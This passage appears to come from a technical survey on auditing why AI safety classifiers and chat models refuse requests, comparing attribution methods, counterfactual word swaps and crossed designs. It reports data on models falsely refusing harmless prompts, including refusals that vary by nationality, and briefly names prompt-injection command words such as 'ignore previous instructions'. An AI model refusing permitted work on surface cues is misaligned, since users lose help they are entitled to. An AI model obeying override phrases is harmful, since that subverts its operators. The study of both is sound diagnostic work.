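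The perfect scores call for caution, since each row of the table rests on only 22 to 28 evaluations. Delaunay describes these as all the instances in which a model followed the rule, but they are probably a sample. The 16 two-word "or" cases, put to four models in two forms, make 128 evaluations, and the compliance rates imply that the models followed the rule in at least half of them. The comparison with chance is also erratic. A random ranking scored 0 on the two-word "or" rules and 0.405 on the three-word ones, which is not far below LIME's 0.571.

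A bigger problem for auditors is that measuring precision requires knowing how many triggers there are. Delaunay knew to look at the top three words. An auditor with a ranked list has to decide where to stop, and the sizes of the scores are only a partial guide. With three "or" triggers, the two Shapley variants gave the triggers about 81% of the total positive credit and spread the rest over words unrelated to the planted rule.

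### Saturation and log-odds

Leave-one-out misses these triggers because the probability is already so close to 1 that deleting one trigger hardly changes it (saturation). In Delaunay's notes, deleting one of two "or" triggers left the probability between 0.97 and 0.999.

The model's internal evidence can fall a good deal while the probability barely moves. A common way to express that evidence is as log-odds:

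$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In one of Delaunay's examples, a medical note contains two signs of an emergency. Removing one reduces the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. An auditor looking at the probability may decide that the sign hardly mattered.

Delaunay therefore calculated Shapley values on the log-odds as well as on the probability. The log-odds version helped show how the triggers combine. As the table shows, it did not help find them, because the probability version had already ranked them at the top. To study the combinations, Delaunay computed interaction scores among the highest-ranked words and checked whether the scores identified the right pairs with the right sign (negative for "or", positive for "and").

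| Planted rule | Recovered using probability | Recovered using log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Two words, "or" | 82.1% | 100% |
| Three words, "or" | 57.1% | 89.3% |
| Two words, "and" | 100% | 92.0% |

Delaunay explains that log-odds separate values that the probability scale squeezes together near 1. A probability of 0.97 is 3.5 in log-odds, and 0.999 is 6.9. The same stretching happens near 0, where it exaggerates meaningless changes. If one trigger of an "and" rule is missing, the probability should be close to 0, but a change from 0.0001 to 0.001 still adds 2.3 to the log-odds, more than the 1.7 lost in the example above by removing a real sign of an emergency.

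But using log-odds isn't enough by itself. Delaunay also tried a simpler interaction test that removes only the two words being tested, separately and together, from the full note. With three "or" triggers, the third stays in every version. This test recovered the rule in 3.6% of cases on both scales. Each trigger has a responsibility of only 1/3, and changing the scale doesn't make up for removing too few words at once.

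These methods also need a probability and many queries. Delaunay used up to 512 versions of each note, which took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds per note on the faster decision models and would take an estimated 4 to 41 minutes on a model that writes out its answers. An auditor who gets only "blocked" or "allowed" cannot compute log-odds or see the small changes that let leave-one-out find some of the triggers.

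### Logic tasks and duplicated text

In *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024) trained small neural networks on logic tasks, such as "output 1 if input A or input B is on". They generated every possible combination of inputs, so they could list which inputs were enough for each answer. Every task also included inputs that made no difference, which an attribution method should score lower than any input the answer needs.

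*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) extended the work from 12 methods on 9 datasets to 14 methods on 21. No method met the standard consistently in any type of task, even for networks with perfect accuracy. Integrated gradients did best on this measure, but it scored at least one needed input below a useless one in 26% of samples (averaged over the two possible outputs). KernelSHAP did so in 45%. The paper also counted all the relevant inputs, including the redundant ones, which is a closer test of whether a method finds every trigger. Integrated gradients scored 22% of these below the highest-scoring useless input, and KernelSHAP 36%.

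This seems to contradict Delaunay's perfect scores for KernelSHAP, especially as KernelSHAP had the third-worst average rank of the 14 methods on tasks made only of "or" rules. (It came second on tasks that mixed "and" with "or".) Several differences could explain this. The ranks combine four criteria, only one of which is finding the relevant inputs. The "or" tasks also include cases where the output is 0, and there every input matters because all of them have to be off. And an input that is off still has a value, so KernelSHAP has to compare it with an artificial baseline, while Delaunay could delete a word. As in the theory, the definition of "absent" may matter as much as the choice of method.

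What counts as an error here is also somewhat uncertain. Schwenke and Atzmueller know the logic of the task, but a useless input can slightly change a network's output even if the network always gives the right answer. An attribution method that credits that input may be describing the network correctly. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge this and suspect that it explains part of the poor results for methods such as SHAP.

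Their work also casts doubt on a popular way to evaluate attribution methods when there is no planted rule to check against. An evaluator hides the low-scoring inputs and trains a new network on the rest. If accuracy doesn't drop, the high-scoring inputs are assumed to contain everything needed. But the retrained networks were more accurate than the visible inputs could logically justify, by 22 to 54 percentage points on average depending on the method. Even allowing for good guesses about the hidden inputs, a gap of 4 to 21 points remained. The pattern of which inputs were hidden revealed part of the answer, so a method can pass this test while leaving out a trigger.

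Long prompts raise a different problem, because the same trigger can occur several times. A forbidden instruction might appear in a user's message, again in a retrieved document and again in the conversation history. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score called RISE for such cases. It measures how much information a part of the prompt, $C_i$, gives about the output $T$ once all the other parts are known:

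$$I(C_i;\,T \mid \text{all other parts})$$

RISE then divides each part's result by the total for all parts. If two parts are exact duplicates, each can be recovered from the other, so both get a score of zero. Sengupta and colleagues count this as a strength. They compare it to a traveller who asks three people for directions and follows the two who give the same advice. The second of those two has added nothing, and an explanation that credits both would suggest more independent support than there was.

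That goal is reasonable for someone who wants to know how many independent sources an answer had. It is wrong for an auditor looking for improper grounds, because its definition gives duplicated triggers no credit, just as leave-one-out does. An engineer who wants to unblock a harmless request also needs to find both copies of the trigger. The analogy doesn't quite match the formula either. In the story, the first person keeps the credit, but the formula gives none to either of two exact duplicates.

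The experiments support RISE less clearly than the formula does. One test used 20 reading-comprehension questions with repeated or paraphrased context and measured how much each method split credit among the duplicates, with lower scores being better. RISE scored 0.50, which was better than a method that removes parts of the prompt (0.73) but worse than one based on the model's attention weights (0.29). In a second test, with GPT-2, RISE and the removal method got identical results on both measures.

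### Agreement with human judgement

Most triggers in a deployed classifier are not planted, so researchers often compare attribution scores with words that people have marked as important. Yuan and colleagues tested three attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B this way, using the marked words in XSB, their set of refusal-prone prompts. The words SHAP highlighted matched the marked ones with an accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for integrated gradients and 0.71 for feature ablation, which, like leave-one-out, hides one word at a time.

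The researchers did not measure whether the marked words had caused a refusal. In the prompt "How do I destroy my inbox before Monday morning?", most annotators would presumably mark "destroy", and so would a fixed list of alarming words. Such a list could score well on this test without querying the model. If the model had refused because of another part of the sentence, a method that correctly identified that part would score lower. Schwenke and Atzmueller call this kind of error confirmation bias, because the evaluator rewards a method for agreeing with what people expected.

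The number of refusals used to compute the figures is also unclear. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 91.6% of the 340 safe prompts, so it falsely refused about 29. A comparison covering only those refusals would have a small sample, while one that also covered the other prompts would consist mostly of cases where the marked word did not cause a refusal.

Yuan and colleagues have somewhat better causal evidence from trying to repair the refusals. They used SHAP to find the suspect words and then told the model to ignore them, rephrased the prompt to avoid them, or reduced the model's attention to them. The results for safe prompts on two of the four models were:

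| Model | No repair | Ignore the word | Reduce attention | Rephrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 86.8% | 92.1% | 96.4% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.6% | 93.0% | 96.0% | 98.7% |

All three repairs worked, which suggests that the words played some part. But rephrasing, which worked best, changes much more than one word. The repairs also made the models more compliant in general. Reducing attention to the suspect words raised Llama-2-13B-Chat's compliance with unsafe prompts from 28.5% to 44.0%. A better test would have included a control in which the model was told to ignore some other word, because part of the improvement could come from any interference with the prompt.

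Delaunay's results show that agreement with human judgement can be a poor guide to whether an attribution method finds every cause. The same paper compares attribution scores for Tev1-0.8B with words that people had highlighted as evidence in a reading task. Leave-one-out matched the human choices best, at 58% to 59%, compared with 53% to 57% for the two Shapley variants and 22% for a random ranking. It was also best at picking out the sentences with clinical signs in artificial medical notes. An evaluator who relied on these comparisons would have chosen leave-one-out, which missed more than a third of the triggers when each of three code words was enough on its own to cause the decision.

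One of the artificial notes is a natural case of overdetermination. The patient has been having a seizure for over five minutes and also has very low blood pressure with cold, clammy skin. Leave-one-out gave "seizing" a score of 0.20 and no other word more than 0.05, so a reader might conclude that the blood pressure hardly counted. KernelSHAP did better, giving "clammy" 0.09, but it also gave 0.22 to "emergency", from the phrase "presents to the emergency department". A doctor would call the score for "emergency" a mistake, but it may correctly describe a small model that reacts to the word.

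Delaunay also tested attribution on prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a system's instructions. Of these tests, this is the closest to auditing a safety classifier, and the results were much worse than with planted words. On attacks that the Clef-Flash-9B model had detected, Delaunay checked the top-ranked words against a list of typical command words, such as "ignore", "previous" and "instructions". Precision was 0.328 for leave-one-out, 0.228 for Shapley values on log-odds and 0.087 for ordinary Shapley values. Either the methods failed to find the triggers or the model was reacting to something other than the listed words, and a comparison with a human list can't show which.

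### Separate scores for necessity and sufficiency

An earlier paper, *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022), replaces each word's single score with two, necessity and sufficiency, to provide more information about the word. It studies hate speech detection, where harmless mentions of a group are a well-known cause of false alarms. In the sentence "I hate women", for a good classifier, "women" should have fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but low sufficiency, because merely mentioning women is not hateful.

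Let $x$ be the text, $x_i = a$ the word in question, and $f(x) = y$ the classifier's decision. Let $a'$ be a replacement word and $y'$ the opposite decision. The necessity of the word is

$$N = P\big(f(c_{i\leftarrow a'}) = y' \;\big|\; c_i = a,\ f(c) = y\big)$$

where $c$ is drawn from texts similar to $x$, and $c_{i\leftarrow a'}$ is the same text with the word changed to $a'$. In words, among similar texts that contain the word and get the same decision, it is the share in which replacing the word reverses the decision. Sufficiency goes in the other direction:

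$$S = P\big(f(c_{i\leftarrow a}) = y \;\big|\; c_i = a',\ f(c) = y'\big)$$

A word's sufficiency is measured on similar texts that lack the word and received the opposite decision. It is the share of these texts that switch to the original decision when the word is inserted. This is looser than Darwiche and Hirth's sufficient reason, because it measures only how often the word is enough in texts that resemble the original.

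Balkır and colleagues estimate a word's necessity and sufficiency by replacing groups of words in the text. The group always includes the tested word when they estimate necessity, and never includes it when they estimate sufficiency. A language model fills the gaps with fluent text so that the classifier doesn't receive sentences with missing words. They trained this model only on texts labelled as neutral. Otherwise it might complete a sentence containing "women" with an insult, and "women" would look sufficient for a decision that the insult caused.

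The two scores suit the problem of several triggers well because they distinguish cases that Shapley values do not. If either of two words is enough for a block, each should have low necessity and high sufficiency. If the filter blocks only when both are present, each should have high necessity and low sufficiency, provided that the method replaces enough of the surrounding text to remove the other word. Each word's Shapley value would be ½ in both cases. Because the method replaces whole groups of words, it also sometimes removes both triggers at once, although Balkır and colleagues give most weight to versions in which only a few words change.

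They checked the scores against errors on HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers. They expected that if a term for a group had high sufficiency in hateful sentences, the classifier would also flag harmless sentences containing it, such as "I live with two [term]". They expected low necessity to go with a different error, flagging abuse of things that are not protected groups, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". They report that different values of the two scores corresponded to different kinds of false alarm. This is stronger evidence than a match with annotators' highlights, because the scores came from one set of sentences and the errors from another.

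A word's high sufficiency in one message doesn't prove that the word is enough to trigger the same decision in every message. If a classifier generally assigns a label based on one feature alone, even though the label's definition requires more, it has learned a false global sufficiency. The example filter's nationality rule is a case of this, because the filter blocks every message that names a nationality, though that is never a good reason to block.

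The direct way to test whether a suspected trigger is enough by itself to cause a block is to put it into many harmless texts. Delaunay's work on prompt injection includes such a test, with 50 legitimate questions containing words such as "password", "override" and "SQL injection". The four larger decision models flagged none of them, and Tev1-0.8B flagged one. This suggests that for the larger models, these words were rarely if ever enough by themselves. With only 50 questions, however, a false alarm rate of up to about 7% is still compatible with the result. The words could also contribute to a block in combination with something else.

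### Triggers that nobody planted

Planted rules test whether a method can find the kinds of trigger the researcher had in mind. Delaunay's triggers were single, unusual words in a note where nothing else pointed to an emergency, and the rule about them was written in the prompt. A trained classifier may react to a tone, a topic or a way of asking that extends over several sentences. Removing any one word then has little effect, and a method that scores words will give each of them only a small score. Perfect precision on "velvet" and "cobalt" is therefore weak evidence that a method can find triggers like these.

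An attribution method that removes words also can't give a score to a trigger outside the text, such as the sender's account status, or to something the message lacks. If a classifier blocks a security question because the writer didn't state a purpose, there is no word to delete. The auditor would have to suspect that the missing purpose matters before thinking to add one.

Planted tests also treat every unplanted word as irrelevant, so they count it as an error when a method credits one, even though the model may have used that word. They can therefore show that a method misses known triggers, but they are much less reliable for judging whether the other words it reports are false alarms.

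An auditor can partly check for unknown triggers by removing everything a method has found and running the message again. If the classifier still blocks the message, as the example filter does with message B once "exploit" is gone, at least one sufficient set of triggers remains. If the message gets through, nothing left in it is enough to cause a block by itself. But a remaining word could still be half of a pair of joint triggers whose other half the auditor deleted, and it could help block a later message that contains both.

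## Experiments that change the request and watch the decision

In counterfactual testing, an auditor changes a request, sends it again and compares the decisions. The auditor needs to see only whether each request was blocked or allowed, not the model's probabilities. The simple fairness test that the example filter passed was also a counterfactual test, so the method's usefulness depends heavily on which changes the auditor makes.

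### How a counterfactual test works

The auditor begins by listing the grounds that might have led to the block. For message B, these could include an intent to attack, the word "exploit", the nationality and the lack of a stated purpose. The test can't find a ground that isn't on the list, and intuition is a poor way to decide what to include. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) ranked more than 71,000 words by how far each one, added to harmless prompts, shifted a model's internal state towards refusal. None of the top ten was among the 99 harm words that the paper had drawn up from the categories of two safety benchmarks.

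Next, the auditor writes edits that each change only one ground. Two inputs that differ in only one feature are called a minimal pair. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) tests models that read images and text together. Its text pairs keep the same image and change a single word or number in the prompt. For one analysis, the researchers kept a pair only if the two versions still differed at exactly one token (the unit of text a model processes) after the model's preprocessing.

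Only a rewrite can remove an intent to attack from a request. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses pairs of harmful prompts and harmless counterparts, produced on a large scale, to train its classifier. The counterparts stay on the topic and keep the alarming vocabulary where possible, but have a legitimate purpose such as history, law or journalism. These pairs suit training better than auditing because each counterpart also names four to six real statutes, cases or similar items, and ends by ruling out operational detail. If a classifier allows the counterpart, an auditor can't tell which of these changes caused the decision.

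Any edit might change the decision just by disturbing the text, so the auditor also needs control edits that shouldn't affect it. If the test version adds "exploit" to a message, the control version adds a neutral word in the same place. The estimated effect of "exploit" is the difference between the refusal rates for the test and control versions.

Measuring those rates requires repeated samples, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that refusal decisions flipped between runs at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, the least random setting, and 19.4% at temperature 1. Judging each prompt by a single answer misclassified 7.6% of them. The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt, and ten or more for decisions about deployment.

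XSTest, the first test set for false refusals, contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts made by minimally changing the safe ones, according to *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A safe prompt and its unsafe counterpart can both contain "kill", for example. Because XSTest changes the harm and keeps the word, it shows whether a model can tell the two requests apart. To learn whether the word contributed to a refusal, an auditor has to change the word while keeping the request the same.

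### Testing every combination

Minimal pairs have the same blind spot as the but-for test. If a message contains H, K and N, removing any one of them changes nothing, while adding any one to a clean message always leads to a block. The effect of a trigger depends on what else is in the message:

| Other triggers present | Without N | With N | Effect of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | allowed | blocked | 1 |
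| H | blocked | blocked | 0 |
| K | blocked | blocked | 0 |
| H and K | blocked | blocked | 0 |

Averaged over all eight combinations, the nationality, H and K each have an effect of ¼. A crossed design tests every combination. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) uses this design for manipulative styles of prompting. It switches four styles on and off under two versions of the system prompt and runs all 32 combinations on the same tasks.

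That paper mainly estimates average effects, which would not be enough to audit refusals. If the filter blocked only messages with all three triggers, each trigger would again have an average effect of ¼, because it would change the decision only when the other two were present. The nationality would also have an average effect of ¼ in a filter that ignored H and K and blocked a random quarter of the messages that name it.

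A regression with interaction terms separates these cases. With each trigger coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent, the refusal rate is

$$b_0 + b_H H + b_K K + b_N N + b_{HK}HK + b_{HN}HN + b_{KN}KN + b_{HKN}HKN$$

Under the "or" rule, each single-trigger coefficient is 1, each pair coefficient is −1 and the three-way coefficient is 1. Under the "and" rule, the three-way coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0. The coefficient $b_N$ is the effect of naming the nationality in an otherwise clean message. Without the interaction terms, the regression would fit the "or" rule badly. It would give each trigger a coefficient of ¼ and predict that the filter blocks half of all clean messages and 125% of those with all three triggers.

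Statistical packages usually fit yes/no outcomes on the log-odds scale, and an interaction measured in percentage points can vanish in log-odds, or the reverse. If the refusal rate is 2% with neither trigger, 20% with either one alone and 75% with both, the pair adds 37 percentage points more than the two separate effects would, but there is almost no interaction in log-odds. An auditor should therefore report the refusal rate for each combination, so that readers' conclusions don't depend on the auditor's choice of scale.

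### Running fewer tests

Engineers who test aircraft software also face too many combinations. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) found decisions with more than 36 conditions in real avionics code. At 100 tests a second, trying all combinations of 36 conditions would take about 22 years. For the most critical software, aviation guidance requires only that the tests show each condition can change the outcome independently, which in general takes at least n + 1 tests for n conditions.

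For a three-input "or", the four tests are one message with no trigger and three with a single, different trigger each. The filter should allow the first message and block the other three. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that any true input to an "or" masks all the others, so each trigger needs a test without the rest. They also warn against testing only the extremes. Comparing a message containing two triggers with one containing neither can't distinguish "A or B" from "A and B", or from a rule that uses only one of them.

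These four tests suit the example filter because its rule is known. An "and" rule needs a different set, with one message that contains every trigger and others that each leave out a different trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the rule could run both sets, which for ten triggers means 22 tests instead of the 1,024 needed to try every combination. With three triggers, the two sets cover all eight combinations.

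With more triggers, testing each feature alone and then removing each one from the full set can still miss part of a mixed rule. Suppose the earlier filter applies K and N only to accounts with a risk flag R, and the auditor also tests an irrelevant feature X. No feature causes a block alone. Starting from all four, removing K, N or X changes nothing, so the nationality N looks as irrelevant as X. To see N's effect, the auditor has to keep R, remove K, and compare the decisions with and without N. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) describes a compiler that works out such masking automatically, but it uses the program's own logic, which an outside auditor of a trained classifier doesn't have.

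NASA's guidance on software with several conditions starts with the simpler remedy of rewriting the requirement, if possible, to separate them. A safety classifier that itemised its verdict would similarly separate the possible causes for auditors.

Delta debugging instead shrinks a single blocked message until it is "1-minimal", meaning that removing any one remaining element unblocks the message. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), which uses the algorithm to shorten prompts, credits it to Zeller and Hildebrandt. According to *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020), it was first used to shorten long bug reports for the Mozilla browser.

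Zhou and colleagues tested refusals by six models with a program that splits a refused prompt in two, removes one part and sends the rest. If the model still refuses, the program continues with the shorter text. If the model answers no matter which part is removed, the program tries removing smaller parts, moving from sentences down to words. It used about 14 queries per prompt on average.

With message B, the program would go wrong at its first step. Suppose the first sentence contains "exploit" and the second names the nationality. The program removes the first sentence and the filter still blocks the second, so the program permanently discards "exploit" and returns the nationality. If the sentences were in the opposite order, it would return "exploit".

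Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt may have several minimal triggers, but their method returns only one because listing them all would take too many queries. As with attribution methods, an auditor can look for others by replacing the trigger found and searching again. If that trigger has several parts, the auditor should replace them one at a time. In the filter with the risk flag, for example, removing both N and R at once would let the message through, and the auditor would miss K.

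Their repair experiment suggests that refused prompts may often contain more than one trigger. They reworded only the fragment the search had found and sent the prompt again. On OR-Bench, a large set of prompts that look harmful but are meant to be harmless, this ended 52% of the refusals on average, compared with 64% when a model rewrote the whole prompt. On XSTest, whose prompts are less than half as long, the figures were 86% and 83%. Second triggers would explain many of the remaining refusals on OR-Bench, but the reworded fragment may still have sounded dangerous, and some of the prompts really are harmful. In a sample of 300 expert-labelled prompts, OR-Bench's filtering method passed 28% of the harmful ones as safe.

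Shortening a prompt can introduce a reason for refusal that the full prompt didn't have. One of Zhou and colleagues' prompts asked how to write a misleading email for a security awareness exercise. Their search reduced it to "create misleading", which no longer mentions the exercise or suggests a harmless purpose. They acknowledge that a fragment may cause a refusal for a different reason than the original prompt did.

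Random variation adds to the problem, even though the searches ran at temperature 0. A single atypical reply can send a search to the wrong fragment, and if one reply in 20 were atypical, about half of all 14-query searches would contain at least one.

### How many prompts to send

Suppose a model refuses 10% of prompts that don't name the nationality, and the auditor wants to notice if naming it doubles the rate to 20%. A standard formula for the number of prompts in each cell (each combination of triggers) is

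$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two refusal rates and $\bar p$ is their average. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%, which *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) gives as the usual convention. The result is about 199 prompts per cell, or 1,592 for all eight combinations. Telling 10% from 15% takes about 686 per cell. Interactions are more expensive still. An interaction between two triggers compares four cells instead of two, so detecting one of the same size takes roughly twice as many prompts in each.

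The formula relies on a normal approximation, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using one with fewer than a few hundred data points. A small audit should use exact tests instead.

Using the same base prompts in every cell usually reduces the number of prompts needed. If changing the nationality turns 12% of prompts from answers into refusals and 2% from refusals into answers, about 108 prompts are enough. McNemar's test, the usual analysis, uses only the pairs whose two results differ. *ICAT* (2026) applies it to video-generating models, using pairs of scenes that differ in one safety-relevant condition. For the model Veo 3.1, a hazard appeared only in the risky version of 15 pairs and only in the safe version of one, which would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0005). Four other models never showed a hazard in either version, so the test couldn't show whether the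 condition affected them. An auditor has the same problem with a model that refuses both versions of every pair.

Sampling more answers to the same prompts doesn't make up for having few prompts. Suppose each of 20 prompts is answered ten times. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.8, the 200 answers carry about as much information as 24 independent ones. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore advises researchers to plan around the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts.

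In *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), the wording of the question made a substantial difference when models counted items in lists. Testing many lists with the same question assumes that wording makes no difference. Experiments on refusals therefore need many base messages and several versions of each trigger.

### Adding and replacing single words

Zhang and colleagues took 24 pairs of words, each with a harm word and a neutral word of matching length, such as "bomb" and "garden", and added every word to each of 96 prompts. They measured the model's internal state just before it answered, and subtracted the state with the neutral word from the state with the harm word. About 30% of the resulting shift (by squared size) was common to all the combinations, 32% depended on the prompt, 15% on the word, and 23% on the particular combination. An auditor who used only one base message could not separate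 these parts.

The researchers measured refusals in separate experiments on eight models, with ten answers per prompt. In one, they inserted an unrelated harm word into 130 prompts that were labeled harmful in their source but that every model had answered at least some of the time. Placing the word at the end of the prompt raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. Placing it in the middle raised the rate by at most 21 points, and in one model not at all. The researchers compared these results with the unchanged prompts, so part of the rise could come from adding any stray word.

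A smaller experiment included the missing control. The researchers took 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused less than 1% of the time and added the ten top-ranked words, mostly sexual terms and slurs, one at a time. Refusal rates rose to between 26% and 58%, depending on the word, compared with at most 9% for the neutral words. Adding one word was therefore often enough to make this model refuse an otherwise harmless prompt.

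Zhang and colleagues also took OR-Bench prompts that were meant to be harmless but that a model had refused, and replaced one suspect word in each with a synonym that has no harmful association. Refusal fell by 3 to 28 points across the eight models. Replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points, so the suspect words mattered. But even a 28-point fall leaves many of the refusals in place, and some of those prompts presumably contained another trigger that was enough to cause refusal on its own.

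### Triggers learned from training data

Swapping words can fail to reveal a trigger if the model reacts to content. Xue and colleagues reworded their cleaned-up training queries in three steps, starting from a refusal rate of 71%. Using different words for the same things and actions lowered the rate by less than one point, dropping one element of the scene lowered it to 64%, and dropping several lowered it to 45%. The model had apparently learned to react to offices, filing cabinets and documents more than to the exact words for them.

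The Llama 2 results show why a test that rewords queries needs a baseline from before safety training. After the training, the model refused 94.7% of the cleaned-up queries and 61.9% of the most loosely reworded ones. Before the training, the rates were 22.2% and 3.2%. Some of the drop in refusals therefore comes from the rewording making the queries milder.

Xue and colleagues also checked their explanation by changing the training data. Before any safety training, the Llama 3 model refused 5% of the queries in Koala, a general set of user questions. After training on harmful examples and about 22,000 ordinary harmless ones, it refused 57%. When 248 harmless examples based on the cleaned-up queries replaced the ordinary ones, it refused 21%, but the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the new examples,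 because the model trained with the ordinary ones also refused 96% of grade-school maths problems, which suggests that something had gone badly wrong in that run.

Separate classifiers also pick up cues from their training data. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for such cues in the training data of WildGuard, which classifies prompts as safe or harmful. They scored how strongly each word $w$ goes with a label $y$:

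$$\text{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

A word scores high if it often appears with a label and the label is more likely when the word is present. Many harmful examples were commands and many safe ones were questions, so the words linked to "harmful" included "write", "create" and even "the", while those linked to "safe" included "what" and "how".

The researchers then generated nonsense prompts of 1 to 100 words, drawn at random from the 100 words most strongly linked to harm. WildGuard and another classifier, NemoGuard, generally blocked more of these prompts as they got longer. Using random vocabulary instead did not have this effect. The harm-linked words can evidently push these classifiers towards blocking, but nonsense prompts can't show how often those words decide the outcome for real requests.

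Tasawong and colleagues also tested six classifiers on six datasets. WildGuard's precision, the share of its blocks that were correct, was 98.4% on XSTest and 39.9% on OR-Bench. XSTest's safe prompts contain far more of the words linked to "safe" than OR-Bench's do, which fits the keyword explanation. A good result on XSTest may therefore not carry over to requests that users phrase as commands. But WildGuard also caught 91.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, which contain just as many of these words. A classifier that relied mainly on keywords should have missed many more of those prompts.

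### A test of nationality

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, crossed two nationalities with six descriptions of mental health and five social situations, such as renting a room or working with someone. One set of prompts asked how the model would feel about the situation, and another asked what should be done. The researchers sent every prompt in two phrasings to three small open models. Gemma 3 and Mistral answered everything. Llama 3.1 did not:

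| Prompts | American | North Korean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| How would you feel? | 20 of 60 refused | 43 of 60 refused | 2.15 |
| What should be done? | 33 of 60 refused | 58 of 60 refused | 1.76 |

The 95% intervals for the two ratios are 1.52 to 3.31 and 1.51 to 2.07, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. Llama also refused some American versions, which suggests that the mental health descriptions or the situations were triggers too. The totals average over those descriptions and situations, so they don't show whether "North Korean" alone would trigger a refusal. With only two nationalities, the comparison also can't separate a reaction to North Koreans from a reaction to foreigners in general.

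The study also shows that the method of counting refusals can affect the result. The researchers first searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe. This missed 20 refusals with a curly apostrophe, all for North Korean prompts, and the second ratio came out as 1.15.

Many bias audits would have missed the disparity because they discard refusals before scoring the answers. Including the refusals did not help, since most of the scoring tools rated a polite refusal as unbiased, which made the group that Llama refused more often look better. With one bias lexicon, including them lowered the North Korean prompts' score on the first set from 2.16 times the American score to 1.95 times. No single refusal can show that one group is refused more often, so an auditor has to compare refusal rates directly.

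### Edits that change the request

All these comparisons assume that the edited prompt makes the same request as the original, apart from the change under test. Zhang and colleagues checked this for their synonym replacements with two other language models. One classified 61% of the edited prompts as making the same request, and the other 79%. For replacements of unimportant words, the figures were 86% and 97%. Among the edits that both models classified as making the same request, refusal fell by 2 to 16 points instead of 3 to 28. Part of the original effect probably came from milder requests, although the filtering may also have removed some of the most effective synonyms.

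Other edits changed the meaning more. When the trigger was a phrase such as "without getting caught", the researchers deleted it, and refusal rates for these supposedly harmless prompts fell by 4 to 50 points. The judges accepted at most 13% of these deletions as the same request, so the model may have been right to treat the two versions differently.

Adding words has the same problem. When Qwen3.5-4B refused a harmless prompt that ended with one of the top-ranked words, it treated that word as part of the request 98.6% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found that combining triggers can make a prompt actually harmful. They had a model write harmless prompts around one, two or three refusal triggers, then removed the unsafe or doubtful results. About 30% of the prompts with one trigger passed, but only 12% of those with three. A crossed design is therefore weakest in the cells with many triggers,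 where it is hardest to keep H absent.

It is possible to remove several cues from a text without changing its meaning. *UNMASK* (2026) studies classifiers that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In one example, deleting "all" twice and rewording "no one knows" removed four misleading cues, and the sentences still contradicted each other. Removing cues together also avoids the masking that makes one-change tests fail. For refusals, an auditor could have people who don't know the results check that the original and edited versions make the same request, and report the effect separately for the pairs they accept.

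### When a suspicious word is real evidence

Developers could object that a suspicious word is often more than a surface cue. Suppose one request in 100 is an attack, and the word "exploit" appears in half of the attacks and in 2% of the other requests. A request containing the word then has about a 20% chance of being an attack, up from 1%, so a classifier that ignored the word would lose useful information.

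To reduce WildGuard's reliance on harm-linked words, Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the words, and subtracted a share of the classifier's score for the shuffled text from its score for the original. At the strongest setting, average precision rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but recall, the share of harmful prompts that WildGuard caught, fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. This is some evidence that the words had been helping WildGuard catch harmful prompts. A weaker setting raised precision by 2.3 points and lowered recall by 1.4 points, so some of the reliance could be removed with little loss of recall.

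A suspicious word should count less as evidence of harmful intent when the rest of the message explains it. An auditor can test for this by adding the word to some messages with an unclear purpose and to others with a plainly harmless one, such as a question about installing a security update. If the classifier uses the word as evidence of intent, its refusal rate should rise much more for the unclear messages. A similar rise in both groups would suggest that the classifier reacts to the word regardless of context, which would lead to more refusals for security professionals who use such words in their ordinary work.

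The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest a surface cue, but not decisively. When told in a separate chat that a word was there by accident, Qwen3.5-4B could often name the inserted harm word, yet refusal also rose by 19 to 33 points on the prompts where it could. But the model didn't have that hint when it answered the full prompts, and a reader without it might also take the word as part of the request.

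The objection is much weaker for nationality, because a standard that forbids decisions based on nationality applies even if nationality predicts attacks in some set of past requests.

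## Experiments inside the model on whether different grounds leave different traces

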